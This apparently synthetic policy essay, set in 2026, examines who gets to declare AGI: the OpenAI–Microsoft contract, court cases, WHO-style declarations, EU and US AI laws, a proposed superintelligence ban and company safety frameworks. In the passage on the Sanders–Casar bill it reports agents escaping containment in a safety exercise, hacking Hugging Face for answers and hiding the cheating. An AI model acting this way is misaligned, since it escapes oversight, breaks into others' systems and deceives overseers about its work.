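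Both sides gained from dropping the clause. Microsoft could now count on being paid whatever OpenAI announced, and it no longer paid OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI could sell through every cloud, and the amount it owed Microsoft was capped. Analysts whom Foley interviewed also saw benefits unrelated to AGI. One thought the new terms would ease regulators' worries about Microsoft locking in its customers, and another pointed to a general shift towards buying AI from several suppliers. The companies may simply have wanted a more predictable deal, and need not have concluded that AGI was impossible to define.

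OpenAI's president, Brockman, welcomed people to the AGI era on 3 September 2026, a little over four months after the AGI trigger was removed from the company's contract with Microsoft. A year earlier, when OpenAI alone could decide whether AGI had arrived, the same statement would have raised the question of whether Microsoft was about to lose its licence. By September 2026, it affected no known payment or right between the two companies. OpenAI had less reason to exaggerate, since it could no longer escape a contract by declaring AGI, but it also had less reason to be precise. Siegler blames the clause for much of the term's importance, and considers OpenAI "flippant" for using the term so casually once the clause was gone.

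### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 Charter also commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. OpenAI wrote that it feared a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

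The trigger in OpenAI's Charter takes effect before AGI exists, when help with safety is most useful, but this means it depends on a forecast. OpenAI would have to judge that a competitor was close to building AGI, that it was ahead of OpenAI, and that its values and safety practices were good enough. The Charter assigns none of these judgements to an outsider, and no competitor signed it.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise to step aside for a safer competitor still stands. On 26 April 2026, the day before the amended Microsoft deal, Altman set out five principles for the company in *Our principles* (2026) and did not repeat the promise. He wrote only that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with "governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Desmarais concluded in *OpenAI just changed its principles.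 Here's what's changing* (2026) that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Altman did not withdraw the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June, and he promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change. But a company that still meant to act on such a costly promise would probably have mentioned it. OpenAI's more recent statements also suggest that it is less likely to do so. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman defended commercial competition as a source of progress and choice, and as a safeguard against concentrated power. They also proposed shared safety standards, a form of cooperation, but companies can share standards and still compete.

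OpenAI's promise to stop competing covers only a project that approaches AGI "before we do". If Astra is AGI, no competitor can get there first, so the promise can never apply, which its drafters may not have intended. Otherwise, the promise could still apply, and OpenAI would have to ask whether another company is closer. The person whose opinion settles whether Astra is AGI works for OpenAI, which would have to stop competing if the promise applied.

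### What the courts have said

No court is known to have ruled on whether a model is AGI. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, left and later started a competitor, came closest to getting such a ruling. In February 2024 he asked a California state court to find that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He withdrew the suit that June, before any judge had considered the question, and later sued again in federal court.

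The federal case went to trial in 2026 over whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure unwound, according to Fortune (2026). On 18 May the jury found that he had sued too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach.

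Musk said he would appeal. The judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and, as DW reported, suggested that an appeal might be difficult because whether he had sued too late was a question of fact. Even a successful appeal would probably not produce a ruling on AGI. According to The Conversation's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, the appeal court is likely to consider only a narrow legal point, such as when a reasonable person should have noticed that OpenAI had changed.

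A judge who did reach the question would be interpreting a document rather than settling a scientific dispute. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought in 2023 that generality was enough for AGI, and by that standard GPT-4 qualified. Under the reported profit test, it would have had to be capable of earning about $100 billion. A court could therefore have ruled against Musk on the contract without contradicting the researchers, but newspapers would still have reported that a judge had found GPT-4 not to be AGI.

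### Four possible deciders

Aguilera Briones uses the framework to rate definitions of AGI and to examine who controls them. The questions about control are whether authorship of a criterion is open, whether someone independent certifies that a system meets it, and who may revise it and with what public justification. The answers differ sharply for the four most obvious candidates.

| Who decides | Open authorship | Independent certification | Power to revise |
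|---|---|---|---|
| The developer (OpenAI until October 2025) | Partial: the Charter is public, but the profit test was secret | None | The company, and its partner where a contract is involved |
| A panel set up by the companies (October 2025) | None: the definition is unpublished | Some, though the members and methods were undisclosed | The two companies |
| A public body (hypothetical for AGI) | Yes, if its rules are public | Yes, if its experts have no stake in the result | Governments, through a public procedure |
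| Nobody (September 2026) | No agreed criterion | None | Every speaker, at any time |

The developer does badly on all three counts. Its one real advantage is that it knows the most about its own systems. Outsiders would not have known about the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes proof if the company had kept quiet. Without access to unreleased systems, any other decider would always be judging an older model. A developer's financial interest doesn't make its verdict false, as Aguilera Briones stresses, but it gives others good reason to want the verdict checked.

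A panel could combine inside access with some independence, and most objections to the 2025 version concern how OpenAI and Microsoft set it up. They could have published the definition, named the members, protected them from dismissal and let them publish dissenting opinions. A harder problem to fix is that such a panel answers the question its founders ask. The two companies wanted to know when certain payments should stop, and a definition that is fair to both of them for that purpose might be useless to a labour ministry.

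It is reasonable to let no one decide whether AGI has arrived when nothing depends on the answer. Brockman left the question to his readers, who could disagree with him without affecting anyone's rights. If no one has the power to decide, no company or ministry can take control of the decision. Outsiders can still collect evidence, as the AGI Society did for Astra a week after its release. But the Society could not make OpenAI supply the missing results, and it could not rule on which test counted. Once a duty or a payment depends on whether AGI has arrived, someone needs the authority to do both.

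### Definitional sovereignty

Aguilera Briones wants states to be able to exercise some of this authority and calls this ability "definitional sovereignty", meaning that a country's institutions can set, contest and certify the criterion for deciding when a disputed technological category has been achieved. The argument starts from a division between definition-makers and definition-takers. The definition-makers are mainly a few AI companies, the governments able to regulate them, and the bodies that write standards and benchmarks. Nearly everyone else is a definition-taker, who buys and regulates AI using thresholds they did not write and cannot change.

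Latin America is the main example. The 19 countries in a regional AI index receive about 1.12% of global investment in AI but produce about 6.6% of world output, so few of them can influence how the leading companies define their terms. If a government there measures its progress against a foreign index, it may spend scarce public money on closing a gap that somebody else defined. OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated the AGI threshold in their agreement twice in six months when they no longer liked it. A state that had copied the threshold into its own rules would have had no part in those negotiations.

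Aguilera Briones would have states take part in the bodies that draft standards or adopt a foreign definition of AGI, rather than each write their own. A state that adopts a foreign definition would keep the ability to dispute it, record where it fails local needs and refuse later revisions. Contesting a definition takes analysts rather than data centres, so countries that could never train a leading model can still do it.

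Shared definitions are useful because they let audits and protections work across borders and spare small countries from having to draft their own. If thirty governments each certified AGI separately, a company could pass in one country and fail in another, and the public would hear even more conflicting answers about whether AGI has arrived. Aguilera Briones replies that the target is unaccountable adoption, not harmonisation. That answers the objection in principle, but countries would still diverge from the shared standard whenever they used their right to refuse revisions.

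The wrong people can also gain control at home, where a ministry or a favoured national company may have as much interest in the verdict as a foreign laboratory does. Aguilera Briones's concept therefore requires domestic definitions to be open to public challenge and to review by courts or administrators. The requirement is sensible but demanding, and a country short of expertise may find it easier to take over a definition than to govern it well.

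Another objection is that if every definition reflects somebody's interests, so does a framework for judging definitions. Aguilera Briones acknowledges standing to benefit professionally if governments adopt these ideas. The defence is that everyone has interests, so the fair standard is whether the author has disclosed them and left the criteria open to challenge. By that standard the framework does better than the Microsoft agreement, because outsiders could not read the agreement's definition of AGI and so could not dispute it.

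The most serious doubt about definitional sovereignty is whether AGI is the right term to apply it to. Aguilera Briones assumes that public verdicts on AGI activate contractual rights and regulatory triggers. The best-known contractual right no longer exists, and a government gains little from controlling the definition of "AGI" where a law relies on some other measure. The case for definitional sovereignty is stronger for terms such as "high-risk", which regulators use to decide what companies must do. Aguilera Briones offers AGI as a proof of concept and leaves open whether the argument applies to other categories.

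### The World Health Organization as a model

In public health, an international body already makes contested declarations. Under the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" when an extraordinary event threatens to spread across borders and may need a coordinated response. WHO's Director-General makes the decision with advice from a committee of outside experts. The criteria are public, and member states can amend them.

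Even with expert advice, someone must take responsibility for the decision. In July 2022 most members of the committee on mpox opposed declaring an emergency, but the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway. Outsiders could see that he had disagreed with the majority and could judge his reasons. The companies had made no public commitment to reveal a similar split on the AGI panel of 2025.

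The system's best-known flaw was that WHO could only declare an emergency or not declare one. When the committee on the new coronavirus first met, on 22 and 23 January 2020, its members were divided and WHO did not declare an emergency. The committee complained that the choice was too restrictive and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. Tedros declared the emergency on 30 January. A yes-or-no verdict on AGI would have the same flaw, because experts who agreed that a system was remarkable but incomplete could not say so officially.

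Governments eventually added a warning level to the International Health Regulations. They proposed more than 300 changes and adopted a much shorter set by consensus on 1 June 2024. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* describes the new level, called a "pandemic emergency". *New Definition of Pandemic Emergency*, from the Indian exam-coaching institute Rau's IAS, lists its conditions: a communicable disease that spreads widely, overloads health systems, causes serious social and economic disruption, and requires rapid international action. The regulations also cover a disease at high risk of doing these things, so WHO need not wait until they happen.

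But the committee in 2020 had wanted a level below the ordinary emergency, and the new one is above it. Adding a level helps only if it covers the cases people had trouble deciding, and an outbreak that worries experts without yet amounting to an emergency still has no formal alert of its own.

The reform was also slow. The amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025 (WHO, 2025), more than five and a half years after the committee's complaint. OpenAI and Microsoft needed six months to replace their expert panel's terms. A public body that took five years to revise a definition of AGI would be applying a standard written for systems several generations old. It could avoid some of the delay by letting experts update the tests while governments kept control of the general criteria, but this would give unelected experts more power.

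Governments accept WHO's authority partly because it is limited. A declaration allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, which countries can ignore. The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, notes that the amendments give WHO no new powers. An AGI declaration that stopped payments or imposed legal duties would give companies much more reason to fight the decision or pressure whoever made it.

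The two kinds of declaration also have different purposes. WHO's is a warning, and should sometimes be issued for a danger that never materialises. Aguilera Briones distinguishes using a definition to warn from using it to adjudicate, which aims at a verdict that independent evaluators would share. A body told to warn early about AGI would accept some false alarms, but one deciding when Microsoft's payments should end could not, because each false alarm would move money from one company to the other.

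Finally, WHO can end an emergency simply by reporting that conditions have changed, as it did for COVID-19 in May 2023. People usually speak of AGI as something that arrives once and stays. If a public body certified a system as AGI and later tests showed that the certification was wrong, the body would have to withdraw a historic announcement.

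## What the law does when AGI is declared

As of December 2026, the main AI laws give no legal effect to an announcement that AGI has arrived. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once did, but legislators in the EU, California and New York chose other triggers. Some are compute thresholds, which depend on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Others are capability thresholds, which depend on what the model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws unaided. The developer's revenue and whether the model is on the market can also matter. A company's duties under these laws therefore don't change based on whether it calls its model AGI.

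### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This standard is far lower than AGI, although the wording sounds a little similar. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training GPT-3, a 2020 model that was not generally considered AGI, took about three times that many operations.

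Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and Article 51 gives two ways for a model to enter that class. One is to have "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of a word) it reads, so a model with 100 billion parameters that reads 17 trillion tokens would just pass the threshold.

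The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. Since companies plan their training runs in advance, the notice can be due before the model is finished. A provider may also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size.

The Commission can also designate a model as part of the class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the size of the model and its training data, the number of business users in the EU, and benchmark results. They also include how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use. Researchers measure several of these when they try to define AGI. An official weighing the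 criteria would look at much the same evidence as someone asking whether Astra is AGI, but would not need to answer that question.

Once a model is in the class, its provider must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office run its own evaluation of a model, either to judge compliance when the provider's documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risks. The Office can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious problem, the Commission can require the provider to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

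The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a month before Astra's launch. But, as Constantin points out, Europe has no official check before release. The AI Office cannot evaluate a model under Article 92, however capable, while the company keeps it in-house, as OpenAI did with the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, sets its compute threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a "frontier developer", and a "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million.

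All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control.

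SB 53 goes further than Article 92 in requiring large developers to report on their internal use of their own frontier models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from that use. If the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof took more than 10^26 operations to train, this rule covers OpenAI's assessments of using it internally. But the state receives only summaries and has no power to test the model itself.

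Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law. It uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Astra very likely passes the compute thresholds in all three laws, whether or not Greg Brockman was right to welcome people to the AGI era. Jensen Huang said that OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations per second, a plausible figure for recent hardware, 100,000 of them would pass the EU's threshold in about 28 hours and California's in under 12 days.

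### The voluntary federal review

OpenAI submitted Astra, the first model its president was willing to call AGI, to the US government for review before release. Brockman told reporters that the government "came back with nothing to change", in Constantin's paraphrase. This was not official approval, because the framework gives the government no say over releases, and the review happened only because OpenAI chose to take part.

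Such a review can still be useful, because government specialists may know about threats that a company does not, and a developer that asked for their opinion would find it awkward to ignore a warning. But OpenAI had no legal duty to wait for an answer or act on it. The most visible restriction on Astra came from OpenAI itself. The company had already slowed the release because of the model's hacking abilities, and it then blocked access to the most advanced of them in both the business version and the one planned for paying ChatGPT subscribers.

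The review also offers little protection against a less cooperative company, because a developer could decline to take part if it expected an unfavorable result or wanted to launch quickly.

### Where US law mentions AGI

At least one enacted U.S. federal law names AGI. In July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (2025), which would have required the Secretary of Defense to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" by 1 April 2026. Congress included a version of this committee in the annual defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, but renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Section 1535 directs the committee to analyse technologies that could lead to AGI and propose how the military should evaluate and govern systems more advanced than today's. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027.

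This law treats AGI as a subject to study and does not use it as a trigger for anything. The deadlines are calendar dates, so Brockman's and Huang's statements did not bring them forward or make them pointless. This is a sensible way to use a term without an agreed definition, because a committee can examine several meanings of AGI in one report, while a court applying a penalty would have to choose one.

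Another bill from 2025, the U.S. Senate's S. 2938, would give a similar role to artificial superintelligence. It would create a federal testing programme, partly to help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or escape human oversight. The tests would inform later legislation, and legislators would not need to define superintelligence first.

### Three bills to regulate frontier AI

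By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most advanced models, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan had worked with Representative Jay Obernolte on a June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which opens with a title on governing frontier AI. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is stricter and would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. If the act had been in force in September, OpenAI would have needed that approval to launch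 Astra.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time in a field where Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out less than three months apart.

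A declaration of AGI would matter under these bills only if it led a regulator to examine a model more closely. The bill that comes closest to giving the concept legal force uses a different term for it.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

On 3 September 2026, the day of Astra's launch, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development. Superintelligence usually means AI that goes well beyond human ability, but their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as a system with capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that could easily be modified to have them. This is almost exactly the usual meaning of AGI, so under that wording, declaring that a model was AGI would have come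 close to declaring it illegal.

The sponsors had narrowed the definition by the time they introduced the bill on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it now covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system that only equals people would no longer qualify under the first part, but one that met OpenAI's Charter definition of AGI might, since the Charter requires AGI to outperform people.

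The bill also has a compute threshold. Work on systems whose training takes 10^25 operations or more would stop at once, and could resume only after a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors' summary calls "the corporate death penalty."

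#### The list of precursors

The bill's most far-reaching trigger is a list of warning signs. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill names six "precursor" traits, which it describes as ones that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of them, and the ban on deployment would include use inside a company. Between them, Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) identify five of the six:

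- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development
- the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity of a system to modify its own functions

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that this list would outlaw AI that people already use. It cites the sponsors' own claims, in a press release, that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If both claims are true, the leading models already show two of the forbidden traits. Reason also objects that criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and that the bill does not define "recursive self-improvement", a term for AI that repeatedly designs and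 builds better AI.

The charge is largely right. A press release does not bind a court, and a judge might read "automate … the process" as requiring a system to take over AI research entirely, which would exclude a model that only helps with parts of it. But the alternative condition, "greatly accelerate", is much easier to meet. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. Lawyers could argue over whether doubling counts as "greatly", and a company that judged this wrongly would risk prison sentences.

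Other traits are even easier to find in existing systems. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. This would be strong evidence of both hacking and deception. Unlike the pause, the ban on precursors has no compute threshold in Reason's and Roll Call's descriptions, so it could also cover small models that are otherwise unremarkable.

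#### The sponsors' case

Sanders and Casar would probably not see all of this as a flaw, since they believe today's leading systems are already dangerous. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, they say they aim to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control". Sanders told reporters that if industry leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. He warned of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. Casar argued that companies in other industries don't get to choose safety rules to suit their tolerance for risk. He also said the bill would not pause all AI, and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

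Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of AI companies support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. Cerón Uribe said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Cappelletti also notes that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

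Even some critics of the industry think the bill goes too far. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, but opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

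Lawmakers have a good legal reason to use precursors. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* argues that a ban cannot define AGI as whatever might lead to human extinction, because the law has to act before the harm occurs. It recommends "crisp thresholds" and concrete precursors, like those in nuclear treaties. It also recommends strict liability, so that prosecutors need not prove what the developer intended. Sanders and Casar did use precursors, but theirs are not crisp. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium, but deception is harder to use as a threshold because almost any capable language model can deceive someone in some setting. A workable version would have to specify a test, the conditions under which evaluators run it, and a threshold score.

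Casar has since suggested a narrower bill. In November he posted "Ban RSI", for recursive self-improvement, and told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be "a really important priority" in the next Congress and might win some Republican votes. It would avoid the problem with deception, but its drafters would still have to define how much help from AI turns ordinary research into self-improvement.

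### Comparing the triggers

These laws and bills rely on four main kinds of trigger, and each fails in a different way.

| Trigger | Examples | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10^25 operations in the AI Act and the Sanders–Casar pause; 10^26 in SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Developers know it before training ends | Better methods produce the same abilities with less compute |
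| Capability | "High-impact capabilities" in the AI Act; the Sanders–Casar precursors | Closest to the harm that legislators fear | Needs good tests, and usually a finished model |
| Company size | $500 million in revenue in SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Easy to check, and spares small firms | A small firm can build a dangerous model |
| Speed of progress | Growth limits in the SAFE AI Act | Could slow a sudden jump | Depends on which measure and which starting date the regulator chooses |

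Most regimes combine triggers. In California, compute determines which models count, and revenue determines which developers have the heaviest duties. The AI Act starts with compute and lets the Commission correct the result based on capabilities. Combining triggers makes sense because their errors differ, but the order matters. If a model has to pass a compute threshold before anyone considers its abilities, the capability test will miss any dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold.

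In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised California's governor, Gavin Newsom, on thresholds three months before he signed SB 53. They called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommended that policymakers start from the outcome they want. For example, a rule meant to detect harm after release might count users, while one meant to identify expensive models in advance might count operations. They also wanted a way to update thresholds over time, by changing the number or replacing the measure.

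SB 53 follows this advice only in part. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature has to enact them. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and member states can block. That should be faster, but it leaves more of the law's scope to officials.

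### How well the compute threshold works

A disclosure by Anthropic on 4 December 2026 shows why updating matters. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. He added that public estimates of the models' training compute had usually been too high.

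Under SB 53, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model", even if it is among the best in the world. The law would not require Anthropic to publish a report when it released such a model, or to tell the state about a safety incident involving it. The company is probably still covered, because Kaplan wrote "most" rather than "all", and a developer that has trained even one model above the threshold needs a framework for managing its risks. But the framework only has to deal with frontier models as the law defines them. Anthropic could choose to apply it to its other models too, but the law was supposed to make that kind of voluntary choice unnecessary. The RAISE Act will have the same gap.

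The AI Act can cover models that a 10^26 threshold misses. Its own threshold is 10^25 operations, so any Claude model between the two still falls under the presumption. Kaplan gave only an upper limit, so it is unclear how many models fall in that range. A model below 10^25 also belongs in the Act's higher class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, because the Act uses compute only as a proxy for capability. However, the Commission would have to identify such a model itself or rely on its provider to report it.

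The problem will get worse if training keeps becoming more efficient. Kaplan wrote that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from better algorithms rather than more compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) had earlier estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a "frontier" model, using about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later. After roughly 15 months, the developer could do it with fewer than 10^25, which is below even the European threshold.

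Legislators could respond by lowering the compute threshold, but each reduction would also cover more models that are no longer remarkable. They could also add a capability test, so that a model would count as frontier if it either used enough compute or scored high enough. The AI Act does roughly this. Adding a test costs more because somebody has to run it and keep it current.

Compute is still useful as a trigger because developers know before training a model how much they plan to use. They can fully measure the model's abilities only afterwards, when someone may already have stolen or misused it. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Compute works as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act also use it to decide which models to exempt from that scrutiny. The label "AGI" would work less well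 for either purpose, since a developer could avoid the trigger by not using the word.

### Triggers based on speed

The main alternative is to regulate how quickly capabilities grow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed one version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A company that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next, so that people had time to test it first. Amodei also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training, but opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

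A required wait between model generations avoids the question of whether any model is AGI. It would apply whenever a new model was much stronger than the last, however strong the last one was. But somebody would have to decide what counts as "much stronger". METR's finding that progress had doubled is relative to one earlier period and covers only well-specified tasks, and a different period or set of tasks could have given a different figure. Companies could also avoid the wait by dividing a large improvement into several small ones.

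In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest a more modest use of such measurements. They advise governments to stop asking when AGI will arrive, prepare for a range of possible futures, and agree in advance on observable events that should make them revise their plans. Examples include an AI system completing software projects that last several weeks and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

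The second event resembles the first precursor in the Sanders–Casar bill. But if RAND's trigger went off too early, officials would hold an unnecessary review, while a mistake under the bill could send someone to prison. A vague or noisy measure may therefore be good enough for RAND's trigger but unacceptable for the bill. Both would depend heavily on information from the companies, which are best placed to know how much of their research AI does. Sarma and colleagues warn that companies may not want to share it, partly because they fear what regulators would do.

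### What a declaration can still do

No law makes AGI a trigger, but a declaration could have legal consequences indirectly. In the EU, if a company declared that a model below the AI Act's compute threshold was AGI, the Act's scientific panel might alert the Commission, which might designate the model after considering the criteria in Annex XIII. The declaration would be a reason to investigate, but the designation would have to rest on evidence about the model. No designation is known to have followed the September statements. Designating Astra was hardly necessary, because a model trained on that scale almost certainly falls under the Act's presumption already.

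A declaration could also become evidence of what a developer knew, which matters because the Commission can fine providers for intentional or negligent breaches and the Sanders–Casar bill would punish recklessness. In US federal courts, a statement by a company's president about its products is generally admissible against the company. Huang's statement would not count as OpenAI's own, since he works for Nvidia.

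Brockman's remarks would probably be weak evidence. He offered them as a personal view, so OpenAI's lawyers could present them as an opinion about a fuzzy term. Even a court that took them literally would still have to ask what danger they showed he had recognised. OpenAI's finding that Astra could reach a critical level of hacking ability is far more specific and would be more useful to someone trying to prove that the company had foreseen an attack. No court is known to have relied on either in this way.

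California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. An announcement such as "Welcome to the AGI era" contains no claim about catastrophic risk. But if a company declared AGI and added that the system could not escape its control, the state could test that claim, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Securities law covers what companies tell investors.

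A declaration can also move legislators, but in September incidents and measurements seem to have given Sanders and Casar more to work with than the word AGI did. They announced their ban on the same day that Brockman said AGI had arrived, but they already had a written summary with definitions and penalties, which they could hardly have prepared in response to that day's briefing. Sanders' announcement referred to the Hugging Face attack, and his later arguments were about leaders who admit that they are losing control. Casar's "Ban RSI" post came the day after METR published its estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, though that sequence doesn't prove that METR's work prompted him.

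Roll Call reported that President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September that he would call AI "superintelligence", because the word artificial "makes it sound fake". This does not change the law. If Congress passed the Sanders–Casar bill, courts would apply the definition in the statute, so chatbots would not become illegal just because the president calls AI superintelligence.

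## Company safety thresholds compared with the AGI label

No law made OpenAI wait for approval before releasing Astra, so the rules that delayed its release were the company's own. Several leading AI developers have published safety frameworks that state what they will do if a model becomes able to cause serious harm. Like some AI laws, these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, but the company sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what happens next.

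### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of AI ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. To qualify, an ability must create a plausible and measurable risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be one that nobody could cause with older tools, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

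OpenAI then sets two thresholds for each kind of ability. A model rated High makes severe harm significantly more likely by known routes, and needs safeguards before release. A model rated Critical could open up a new route to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

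OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, reports the results of its biology tests. Astra scored 55.78% on a set of virology questions, above OpenAI's threshold of 31%, which is roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. It scored 41.36% on questions about published laboratory procedures, below the threshold of 54%. Astra passed three of the four tests for the High level, but only after OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers in one of them so that refusing would not make the model look less capable than it was. It passed none of the four tests for the Critical level. OpenAI therefore treated it as High in biology.

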